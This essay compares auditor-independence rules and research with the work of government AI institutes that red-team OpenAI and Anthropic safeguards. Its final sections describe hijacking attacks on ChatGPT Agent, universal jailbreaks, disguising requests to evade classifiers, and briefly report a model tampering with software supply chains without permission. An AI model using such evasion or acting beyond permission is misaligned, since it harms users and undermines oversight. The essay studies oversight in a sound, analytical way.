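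The auditor may also recommend a fix, such as dividing the two tasks between two people and having the software block any payment approved by the person who added the supplier. The SEC regards such recommendations as a normal result of an audit and believes they improve both the company's reporting and later audits. The company can also hire the auditor for a separate assessment of its controls, provided the audit committee agrees in advance.

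Someone now has to turn the advice into a working control. They must decide which employees get which permissions, who approves payments when the usual person is away, and whether small bills are exempt, and then configure the software. **The rules forbid the auditor from making these decisions or setting up the system.** In the SEC's view, designing and implementing a control "involves decision-making" and so puts the auditor in the role of management. The auditor would also have to test a control it had built.

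The auditor can still be involved while others do this work. If the manufacturer hires a software company to design the new control, the auditor may comment on the draft and suggest improvements, even at the software company's request. The SEC gave almost the same example, using an inventory system. Once the control is running, the auditor may test it and report whether it works, but may not take over the weekly watch for blocked payments, because continuous monitoring is also management's job.

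The rule is clear about the early and late stages of this story but vaguer about the middle. A recommendation can be so detailed that the company only has to copy it, and the SEC did not say how much detail is too much. Two neighbouring rules offer some guidance. An auditor may help a client understand the methods and assumptions behind an actuarial figure, but may not produce the figure. SEC staff also object to an auditor giving a client templates for its financial statements, because they consider this close participation in preparing them. Both suggest that an auditor has gone too far when it supplies something the client can use as is. It is reasonable to infer the same for controls, though the SEC has not adopted this as a test.

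The SEC's 2000 compromise with the accounting firms relied on who took responsibility, letting an auditor design a client's financial systems if managers made the important decisions. Section 201 ended that arrangement, so managers' approval no longer makes design work acceptable. Yet the SEC's case for allowing recommendations still depends on managers judging for themselves whether to follow them. If a company lacks the expertise to question its auditor, the auditor may in effect be making the decision.

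Some self-review remains even when everyone follows the rules. An auditor whose idea a company adopts will eventually test the resulting control, and may be embarrassed to report that the idea failed. The embarrassment should be milder than if the auditor had designed and installed the control itself, since the company or its contractor may be to blame. The SEC accepted this risk because it wanted companies to benefit from what their auditors had learned.

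A firm that helps design a company's financial system before becoming its auditor may still lose its independence. SEC staff reached this conclusion about a system designed in an earlier year, when another firm was the auditor, but first used in the year the new auditor examines. The test is whether the auditor will be examining its own design, even if the consulting contract has ended.

### How the rules have moved since 2003

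The SEC amended its rule in 2020 but left the nine categories of forbidden services unchanged. According to the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants*, the aim was to focus on the relationships and services most likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. Many of the changes concerned who counts as the client. For example, a sister company under the same owner now counts only if both it and the audited company are material to that owner.

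The general standard did not change either, according to *TXCPA's Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), published by the Texas society of accountants. The article criticized the SEC for tidying up the rules while ignoring extensive evidence that firms did not comply with the existing ones. It called for more fundamental reform and more accountability for violations. If that criticism is right, enforcement matters more than the wording of the list.

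The European Union's 2014 Audit Regulation, which covers listed companies, banks and insurers, is stricter. It forbids much of the tax work that American auditors may still do, although member states can allow some of it when the effect on the accounts is small. It also caps an auditor's fees for permitted non-audit services once the auditor has provided them for three years in a row. These fees may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years, so an auditor that averaged €10 million a year from the audit could earn at most €7 million from other services. The cap limits the auditor's financial dependence on the client, which the American list addresses only indirectly.

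European law is also stricter about the design of controls. An auditor may not design or implement a client's financial controls during a period it audits or in the year before the first such period. Companies must also change accounting firms, normally after ten years, though member states can allow longer if the company invites other firms to compete for the work. American rules require only the partners to change.

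Britain kept the 70% cap after leaving the EU, and its rules on services are stricter than the EU's. In 2019 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, replaced the list of forbidden services for these companies with a list of permitted ones, most of which are closely connected to the audit or required by law. The change matters most for services that nobody foresaw. In the United States, an auditor may sell a new kind of service if it passes the general standard and the audit committee approves, whereas in Britain the service is forbidden unless it fits something on the list. The British method is harder to evade, but it can also keep out useful and harmless work until the regulator adds it to the list.

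American regulators are now reviewing their rules. In a statement published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025), the SEC's chief accountant gave two reasons. Companies and auditors increasingly use AI to prepare and check accounts, and private equity investors are buying into accounting firms. An investor with a stake in both an accounting firm and its client could create a conflict that regulators had little reason to consider when they wrote the 2003 rule.

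Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in the *Center for Audit Quality's Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) that SEC staff will update their published answers to common questions, work with the PCAOB to align its standards with the SEC's, and perhaps revise the SEC's own rules. He said in July that the SEC would not propose any rule before 2027.

The PCAOB's part of this is further along. In 2003 it temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing independence standards, and it still uses many of them. Hohl argued in Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) that the board did not need its own rules because independence was the SEC's responsibility. By late November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its staff were preparing a proposal for the first quarter of 2027. They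 are considering whether the board should keep the old standards as they are, given how much they overlap with the SEC's, and whether its other independence rules need changing.

Some press reports described the review as an attempt to weaken the rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that Hohl denied this at a conference in June, saying that "nothing could be further from the truth". But Hohl also spoke of a company whose audit committee felt it had no choice of auditor because of the restrictions. Only the larger accounting firms can audit a big multinational, and each consulting contract may disqualify one of them. Looser rules would give such companies more choice, but would also let more auditors do other work for the companies they assess.

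Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors of larger public companies to give an opinion on the company's controls over financial reporting. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from this requirement, as described in *King & Spalding's SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). Among other changes, the proposal would raise the threshold for the largest class of company from $700 million to $2 billion. Auditors of the newly exempt companies would still have to understand the controls to audit the accounts, and could still recommend fixes, but investors would no longer get the auditor's separate opinion on whether the controls worked.

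## Whether limiting auditors' other services improved audits

Congress banned auditors from doing most consulting for their audit clients before there was much data on whether it harmed audits. The SEC had required companies to disclose information on their auditors' fees only from 1978 to 1982, and again from February 2001, when its compromise rule took effect. Most studies since then have found that companies that buy more non-audit services from their auditor do not get noticeably worse audits. A minority have found harm, and some later work suggests that the early studies looked at the wrong fees.

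The best evidence for any remedy comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. The experimenters changed who chose and paid the auditors and had someone else recheck their work, but did not restrict the auditors' other services. False reports fell by about 80%.

### Judging an audit from outside

An auditor that finds an error and lets it pass has lost its independence, but outsiders almost never see this happen, so researchers look for signs of it in published documents. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) lists the usual signs, each of which can mislead.

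| Measure | What researchers look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Accounting estimates that a statistical model cannot explain | A company that is merging or growing fast may have unusual estimates for honest reasons |
| Small earnings surprises | Profits that match or barely beat analysts' forecasts | Managers can also hit a forecast by cutting costs |
| Restatements | Accounts that the company later corrected | Errors that nobody caught do not count |
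| Audit opinions | Auditors that gave a troubled company no warning | The auditor may have had good reason to expect the company to recover |

Accruals record income or costs at a different time from the cash. A manufacturer that delivers $10 million of machines in December and is due to be paid in February counts the sale in December. Its managers must then estimate how many customers will never pay, and a low estimate raises the year's profit. Researchers estimate a normal level of accruals for each company and treat the rest as a possible sign of manipulation.

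None of these measures separates the two halves of DeAngelo's definition, because bad accounts may get through an audit whether the auditor missed the problem or kept quiet about it. Most also don't separate the auditor's work from the company's. If an auditor installs a good inventory system for a client, the client's abnormal accruals may fall even though the auditor is no more honest than before.

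The amount of consulting is also hard to measure. Many studies use the share of a client's fees to its auditor that goes to non-audit services. By that measure, a company that pays $60,000 for consulting and $40,000 for its audit looks more worrying than one that pays $20 million for consulting and $30 million for its audit, even though losing the smaller client would barely affect a large accounting firm. Some researchers therefore measure how important each client is to its auditor.

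### The first studies of published fees

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first fee disclosures, which companies filed between February and June 2001. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts and had larger abnormal accruals, both possible signs of earnings management. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer of these signs. These results matched what supporters of a ban expected, though the paper found no such link between non-audit services and meeting other profit targets.

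In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew controlled for each company's performance, which affects accruals whoever the auditor is, and found no systematic evidence that auditors gave way to clients that bought more non-audit services from them. Several other teams refined the analysis in different ways, and Romano reports that the original finding did not hold under any of the changes.

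In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam ran a more direct test using going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dread these warnings because lenders and suppliers may stop dealing with the company. An auditor protecting its consulting income should therefore be reluctant to issue one, but the researchers found no link between non-audit fees and the chance of a warning. Auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation may have outweighed the fees.

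Most studies lumped all non-audit services together, but Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) separated them in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*. They compared companies that had restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that had not. An early news report, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, put the sample at 382 restating companies and 443 others.

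Companies that paid their auditor for information systems or internal audit work were not significantly more likely to restate their financial statements. Those were the two services the SEC had failed to ban in 2000 and Congress banned in 2002. Companies that bought tax services were less likely to restate, which supports the SEC's decision to allow most tax work. Restatements had some link to fees for unspecified services. That category could include advice on structuring deals, like Andersen's work on the Raptors, but the label is too vague to tell.

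### Romano's case against the ban

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, used this research to attack the ban as "an exercise in legislating away a nonproblem". Of the 25 studies she counted, 15 found no connection between non-audit services and audit quality, and another found none at the largest firms. Three found that the services improved audits. Five found harm, and one found harm in only one of its statistical models.

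She also cited the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the accounting profession's oversight body had set up at Levitt's request. Its reviewers closely examined 126 audits by the eight largest firms. In 37 of them, the auditor had also sold the client a service other than tax work. They found no case in which the other service had damaged the audit, and judged that it had helped in about a quarter of the 37.

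Romano argued that Congress had acted in a panic before an election and ignored the evidence. Romano thought companies' boards could decide for themselves what to buy from their auditor, and proposed making the ban optional. Two members of the audit panel, Palmrose and Saul, had already made a similar complaint about the SEC's 2000 rule in *The Push for Auditor Independence* (2001), which called that episode "a failure of the regulatory process". Palmrose, who later co-wrote the restatement study, held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers. Rules on independence in appearance exist to address this kind of tie, though it does not make the research wrong.

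Spence and Prentice (2007) disputed Romano's account in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, arguing that the research was more favorable to the Act, and Congress's deliberation more careful, than critics claimed. Romano's own list of studies partly supports them on timing, since 13 of the 25 are dated 2003 or 2004, after the Act passed in 2002. Congress could not have considered those 13 before the vote, except for any that had circulated earlier as drafts.

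Many of the studies Romano counted relied on the same first year of fee disclosures and similar measures, so the 15 findings of no effect are much weaker evidence than 15 independent ones would be. A study can also miss a real effect because its measure is too crude. At least 11 of the 25 studies reported a statistically significant effect in one direction or the other, while chance alone would produce about one in 25 tests at the usual standard. The 11 include two of the 15 counted as finding no effect, which found better audits in at least one of their models. This could mean that consulting helps some audits and harms others, though researchers who try several models are more likely to find a significant effect by chance.

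The panel's review suggests that failures were not common, but it could easily have missed rare ones. If consulting corrupted one in 50 of these audits, reviewers who could recognise every case would still have a 47% chance of finding none among 37. Even a failure rate that low would matter a great deal if one of the failures was as serious as Enron.

The biggest gap in Romano's argument is that nearly all the studies measure fees, which are a sign of dependence. Fees are a poor measure of self-review, because a small consulting job can leave an auditor checking its own work, while a large one may have nothing to do with the accounts. The restatement study came closest to testing self-review by examining information systems and internal audit work separately, and it found no significant harm. Romano is right that the research did not justify the ban, but it also did not show that the banned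 services were safe.

### Fees an auditor hopes to earn

An auditor may be keener to please a client that buys almost none of its other services than one that already buys them all, because the first client could still buy more. A study of non-audit fees already paid would treat the auditor as more independent of the client that buys less.

Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality*, tested this idea on data from before the 2002 Act, when firms pressed audit partners to sell more consulting. Among clients with plenty of room to buy more, those that went on to do so had tended to receive worse audits beforehand. One sign of a worse audit was the mislabelling of ordinary running costs, which can make a company's core business look more profitable. The effect was especially strong at companies with powerful reasons to manipulate their profits.

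This correlation may not be causal, because a company going through a major change might have messy accounts one year and need consultants the next. But the finding fits the SEC staff's warning that an auditor can compromise its independence merely by bidding for future work. The researchers concluded that regulators should look at the relationship between auditor and client over several years and at how firms pay their partners. The SEC's 2003 limits on partners' pay had already addressed part of this.

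The prospect of more work could also make an auditor try harder. According to a summary of a 2022 paper published by the European Accounting Association, companies can use non-audit services as an incentive for auditors to put more effort into an audit. The effect may depend on who awards the work, because managers with something to hide might reward a lenient auditor, while an audit committee that wants accurate accounts might reward a diligent one. If so, pre-approval by the audit committee could matter more than the total fee.

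### Audits since the ban

Comparing audits before and after 2002 does not show what effect the ban had. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the research provided only weak evidence on whether the Act had caused the improvement.

The ban came with a new inspector of auditors, stronger audit committees, and a duty on executives to certify the accounts. The collapse of Arthur Andersen had also frightened the other audit firms. All listed companies in the US faced these changes at about the same time, so researchers had no comparable group of unaffected companies. Better accounts after 2002 are therefore poor evidence that any single part of the package worked.

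The ban also changed what the fee data mean. Before 2002, a large non-audit fee might have paid for a new accounting system. Now it has to come from services that remain legal, such as tax work. Researchers kept using these fees to measure independence, and Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon, in *Is non-audit services a suitable proxy for auditor independence*, asked whether the measure was still adequate. If the law has removed the riskiest services, a study that finds the remaining ones harmless does not show that the ban was unnecessary.

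Other services can also harm an audit by distracting the audit office. In *How Do Audit Offices Respond to Audit Fee Pressure?*, Beardsley, Lassila and Omer (2019) found that offices under pressure to cut their audit fees tended to put more emphasis on non-audit services, and that this combination was associated with lower audit quality. Banning particular services would not solve this problem, because an office can still be distracted by permitted services or by consulting for companies it does not audit.

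In *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?*, Friedman and Mahieux (2021) modelled how competition for audit and non-audit work affects how much a firm invests in the quality of its audits. A ban on non-audit services changes that competition, so it could make audits better or worse even if auditors are no more or less honest than before.

### What auditors learn from other work

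Enron's directors thought Andersen's closeness to the company would help it get the accounting right, which is a plausible idea in general. An auditor that has worked on a company's taxes may know which subsidiaries hold its riskiest positions. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when what a firm learns on one job helps it do another better or more cheaply.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that providing other services can improve audits. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness judged that other services had helped about a quarter of the audits where the auditor provided them, and companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated their accounts less often. The panel's judgment is more direct evidence than a statistical correlation, because its reviewers examined the audits. The tax result may instead arise because careful companies both buy more tax advice and make fewer mistakes.

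Beck and Wu, two accounting scholars, modeled what auditors learn from non-audit services and how the auditors' advice changes the client. If the advice makes the client less risky to audit, the auditor may find it worthwhile to give it for free, in which case fees don't show how involved the auditor has become.

The spillover argument supports letting auditors learn about a client, but it does not require them to build what they will later test. An auditor can learn a great deal about a payment system by examining it and commenting on someone else's design, which the American rules allow. No study has measured how much less an auditor learns this way than by building the system.

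### How investors react

If non-audit fees make an auditor look less independent, investors should pay less for a company's shares when they learn that the fees are high. Frankel and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. On the day companies disclosed their fees, the shares of those with higher fees than expected tended to do worse than their peers' shares. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors were beginning to demand compensation for the risk of a poor audit.

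Investors may have been reacting to the SEC as much as to auditors. Palmrose and Saul complained that the agency had used the disclosure rule to tell companies that large non-audit fees were in themselves a sign of lost independence. After hearing this for a year, investors might sell when they saw a large fee, even if such fees had not worried them before.

The price change also doesn't show whether auditors appeared independent under the SEC's legal test, which assumes a fully informed investor, because real investors saw only fee totals under a few headings. Still, the small reaction suggests that most of them did not regard a high fee as a disaster. In surveys, analysts expressed far more concern than the change in share prices implied.

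### Bias that auditors do not notice

Most of the fee studies assume that a compromised auditor considers the money and deliberately overlooks problems. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that unconscious bias in honest auditors is the larger problem. People who would prefer one answer tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour without realising it. Auditors work with a lot of ambiguous evidence and want to keep their clients. They also usually judge figures that managers have already proposed, and accepting someone else's generous estimate is easier than producing one.

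The three researchers described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, even though they had no fees at stake and no history with it.

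An exercise like this leaves out much of a real audit, including the second partner's review and the threat of a lawsuit, so the 30% figure may not apply to real audits. But if the theory is right, punishment will do little to reduce bias, because auditors cannot resist a bias they do not know they have. A ban on consulting would remove only some of their reasons for wanting to please the client. Bazerman and colleagues wanted auditors to stop consulting and to work under fixed-term contracts that the client could neither end early nor renew.

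### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different approach in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting factories there to hire private auditors. The auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured its pollution, recommended ways to reduce it, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

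The system already had several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

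The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
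3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited factories of this class themselves.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Nothing in the new rules stopped auditors from advising the factories they assessed.

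At the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of the factories just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where the rechecks found only 19%. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

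Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85% of readings as legal, while the rechecks found 56%. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some cheating continued under the new rules, as auditors reported 39% of smoke readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

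About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). The fall was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme pollution, so factories slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up.

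The trial cannot show how much each part of the package contributed, because each factory got all of it or none, but there are some clues. At factories that got the package, the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began. There was no such jump at the other factories. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, probably because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

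The researchers also explain why each part might have failed alone. An auditor paid a higher fee but never rechecked could keep the money and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the measurements.

There are good reasons not to expect such large effects in financial audits. A college can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but a judgment about how much tax a company may owe can't be checked by measurement. The auditors in Gujarat were often making up numbers, whereas much of the worry about accountants concerns honest misjudgment. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that their assignments might need to last longer than a year. They warn that auditors and recheckers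 in Gujarat might have begun to collude if the scheme had gone on for more than two years. About three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year under either set of rules, and assigning independent auditors does not help if the worst offenders can avoid an audit.

Still, the trial is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the bias theory. Close ties to a client may distort auditors' judgment, but auditors with those ties reported far more honestly once they no longer lost business for doing so and someone might check their reports.

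### Which remedies have the best support

The evidence is strongest for combining two measures: stopping companies from choosing and paying their own assessors, and having someone else recheck a random sample of the assessors' work. This is the only combination here that researchers tested in a randomized trial, and it changed both what auditors reported and what factories did. American law adopted neither measure in this form. Audit committees, rather than managers, now hire the auditor, but the company still pays, and PCAOB inspectors review audits without repeating them.

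Rotation by itself looks weak. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but its auditors still falsified readings, presumably because they expected the next factory to want the same favours. Disclosing fees moved share prices a little, but nobody has shown that it made audits more honest. Research on the fees auditors hope to earn gives better support for limiting what audit partners can gain from future sales.

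There is little direct evidence that banning consulting improves the average audit. The better argument for a ban is still that people are poor judges of their own work. The fee studies hardly tested this, because in most of them an auditor that designed a client's accounting system for free would count as perfectly independent.

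## Sorting what AI institutes do for developers by the audit tests

AI institutes sell no consulting, so the research on auditors' fees has little bearing on them. The rule against auditors reviewing their own work does apply, because it depends on what an assessor did for a company, regardless of what the company paid. The audit rules would allow most of what the British and American institutes have done for developers, since the institutes find weaknesses and leave the developers to fix them. The clearest breach would be a US nuclear agency's work with Anthropic, because the agency helped build a filter and then helped test it. Repeated rounds of testing and repair are the hardest work to judge, because after a few rounds it is difficult to tell whether the institute is assessing the developer's work or its own.

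The restrictions on auditors cover only companies they audit. AI institutes meet that condition because they have both assessed developers and helped them from early on. The standards organisation ANSI (2024) reported that the first US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for research on how to evaluate risks and how to reduce them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* similarly says that the British institute's work on safeguards is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their security.

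When an institute has helped a developer, only some of its later tests of that developer's models are self-review. If it helped improve the filters around a model, a later test of those filters is self-review, but a test of what the model can do without them is not. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had worked closely with OpenAI and the finding was unwelcome, but it concerned the model's behaviour, not the safeguards AISI had helped to strengthen.

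Most of the public detail about these collaborations comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each published an account on 12 September 2025. AISI's announcement and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) were short notices that referred readers to the companies' posts for the results. The companies therefore chose which findings to describe. They were vague about who had thought of the fixes, a question that matters a great deal under the audit rules.

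### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

The mildest form of help is to report a flaw and let the developer fix it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer and on websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version.

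The team found two new vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it kept working and produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

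An auditor does much the same when it warns a manufacturer that one clerk can both add suppliers and approve payments to them. CAISI identified the problem, and OpenAI designed and installed the repair. OpenAI did not mention a retest, but if CAISI did one, it was checking OpenAI's work, not its own. None of the SEC's principles would forbid this.

The episode also suggests where a friendly tester might go wrong without lying. A successful attack clearly shows a flaw, but a failure to find one is ambiguous, because the safeguard may be strong or the testers may have given up too soon. If Bazerman and colleagues are right that people read ambiguous evidence in favour of the answer they prefer, bias is most likely to affect the decision to stop looking. CAISI could have stopped when the flaws seemed harmless, and probably nobody would have noticed. It carried on, which is modest evidence of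 independence in fact.

DeAngelo's formula is harder to apply to the second step, reporting. CAISI told OpenAI everything immediately, but the public heard about the flaws from OpenAI, after they were fixed. Some delay is sensible, since announcing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. But an auditor writes its own report for investors, while here OpenAI reported on itself.

CAISI's mission also raises a question about advocacy, because an auditor, the Supreme Court's "public watchdog", owes its allegiance to the public. NIST wrote that the centre's scientists were there "to protect American AI innovations" and that CAISI had "assisted American AI developers" for the past year. Protecting companies from hackers gives CAISI good reason to find flaws, but less reason to publish findings that would embarrass those companies.

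### AISI's rounds with OpenAI

AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and went deeper. In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, such as attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again.

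OpenAI gave the institute access that no ordinary attacker has:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitors, which are AI models that check conversations for misuse
- tests with certain protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts

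The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to AISI's results. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to fix how it enforced its policies or to retrain the classifiers, the models that sort content into harmful and harmless. OpenAI also corrected settings that had let content in or out without moderation.

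Each of AISI's reports on its own resembles CAISI's, but AISI reported repeatedly, and by August it was testing safeguards that its May and June reports had shaped. The audit rules let an auditor recommend an improvement and later test the result, as long as the client designs it. OpenAI said that it strengthened the safeguards itself, but it also described direct work between the technical teams "to better understand and address specific issues". AISI stayed within the limits for an auditor if it only explained the flaws, but not if it worked out the repairs with OpenAI's engineers, because it would then have helped design what it tested.

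AISI had also found a set of universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI used to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many such requests. A system tuned against known attacks will do well against them, but it may do less well against an attacker who thinks differently from AISI. If AISI later failed to break in, that would be weaker evidence that the safeguards work than the same failure by a tester whose attacks OpenAI had not used.

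### "Substantially strengthened"

According to OpenAI, AISI thought their work together had left the safeguards "substantially strengthened". This is much weaker than a clean audit opinion, though outsiders might take the two as equivalent.

An unqualified audit opinion covers the accounts as they stand, whereas AISI's view means only that the safeguards were better in August than in May. If the safeguards had stopped 20% of serious attacks in May and 60% in August (invented figures), AISI would be right, but they would still be poor. OpenAI gave no score for either date.

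It did give some supporting evidence. Towards the end, finding a universal attack that got past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, though such attacks were still possible. OpenAI added that its monitoring would therefore probably catch anyone developing one, and that it would eventually ban them. That is a reasonable prediction, but AISI had worked with account bans switched off, so its tests could not show how soon a ban would come.

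AISI was also partly judging its own work. If it had concluded that the safeguards had hardly improved, it would have been admitting that months of its specialists' work had achieved little. An auditor is in a similar position when it tests a control that it recommended. The SEC accepts that degree of self-review, but the auditor still has to give an opinion on accounts that managers prepared, whereas AISI's reported view is about an improvement to which it had contributed.

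OpenAI reported the institute's view in its own announcement, surrounded by its own explanation. An audit firm, by contrast, signs its opinion and chooses the words, and the client cannot leave out the qualifications. AISI welcomed the post and directed readers to it, so it presumably accepted OpenAI's wording, but its own notice gave no verdict on the safeguards. When a company quotes a government body's praise for its product, the praise promotes the product whether or not the government body intended that. This bears on the principle against advocacy, though AISI's part in it was small.

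There are still good reasons to believe the verdict. Only someone who had tested the earlier versions could say whether the later ones were better, and AISI had unusually good access to both. Its more than a dozen vulnerability reports do not suggest a lenient tester. Red-teamers also build their professional reputations by breaking things, an incentive that auditors mostly lack. AISI kept trying to break systems, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended ones.

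The statement is probably true, but it is a progress report by a participant. A reader who wants to know how strong the safeguards were needs results from someone who did not help improve them. OpenAI mentioned more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns, and work with further outside partners. Results from that work could support or undercut AISI's view, if the testers were free to publish them.

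### Is this just ordinary security practice?

Defenders of the institutes can reply that finding a flaw, letting the company fix it and testing again is not unusual. Software companies hire outsiders to attack their products, and it makes sense to ask the people who found a flaw whether the repair worked.

Both developers gave evidence that continuing work finds more than a single test. OpenAI concluded that lasting collaborations go deeper than one-off evaluations before a release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly says that outside teams need time to learn a system well enough to find its more complex weaknesses. In DeAngelo's terms, both companies claim that familiarity makes discovery more likely. The list of flaws supports this claim, although companies that enjoy working with an institute may exaggerate.

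The reply works well for retesting a particular fix. The tester repeats the old attack, which either succeeds or fails, and another expert with the same access could check the result. Auditors do something similar when they recheck whether a client has corrected a weak control.

Security practice works less well as a model for an overall verdict. A company that hires a security tester wants to know whether it is exposed, and it will suffer if the tester flatters it. Outsiders who hear the verdict cannot question the tester or see what the tester left out. The UK government intends AISI's work for both audiences. Its factsheet on the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report says the work strengthens safeguards in real systems and gives the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. Security practice justifies the help that AISI gives developers, but it was not meant to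 settle whether the public should rely on the helper's opinion. Accountants separate advice from auditing by letting a firm advise almost any company it does not audit.

### Anthropic's classifiers

AISI and CAISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them several early versions, and they examined the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic later gave them newer versions as it improved the classifiers.

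Anthropic gave the institutes' testers a kit much like OpenAI's. It included models with all, some or none of their protections, so that the institutes could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also shared the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on forbidden content, and the classifier scores for each attempt. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases.

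The institutes found a range of weaknesses, including several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic usually responded by patching the flaw or improving detection. For one universal jailbreak, however, it decided that a patch would not be enough and "fundamentally" restructured its safeguard architecture to deal with the whole class of weakness.

Under the audit rules, an auditor's independence depends on who designs a change, not on how much changes, so a redesign doesn't necessarily compromise it more than a patch. If an auditor's criticism persuades a company to replace its entire payment system, the auditor may still test the new system, provided the auditor did not design it. Anthropic described the restructuring as its own response. If the new architecture failed, the blame would fall mainly on Anthropic, and the institutes could say so without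 much embarrassment.

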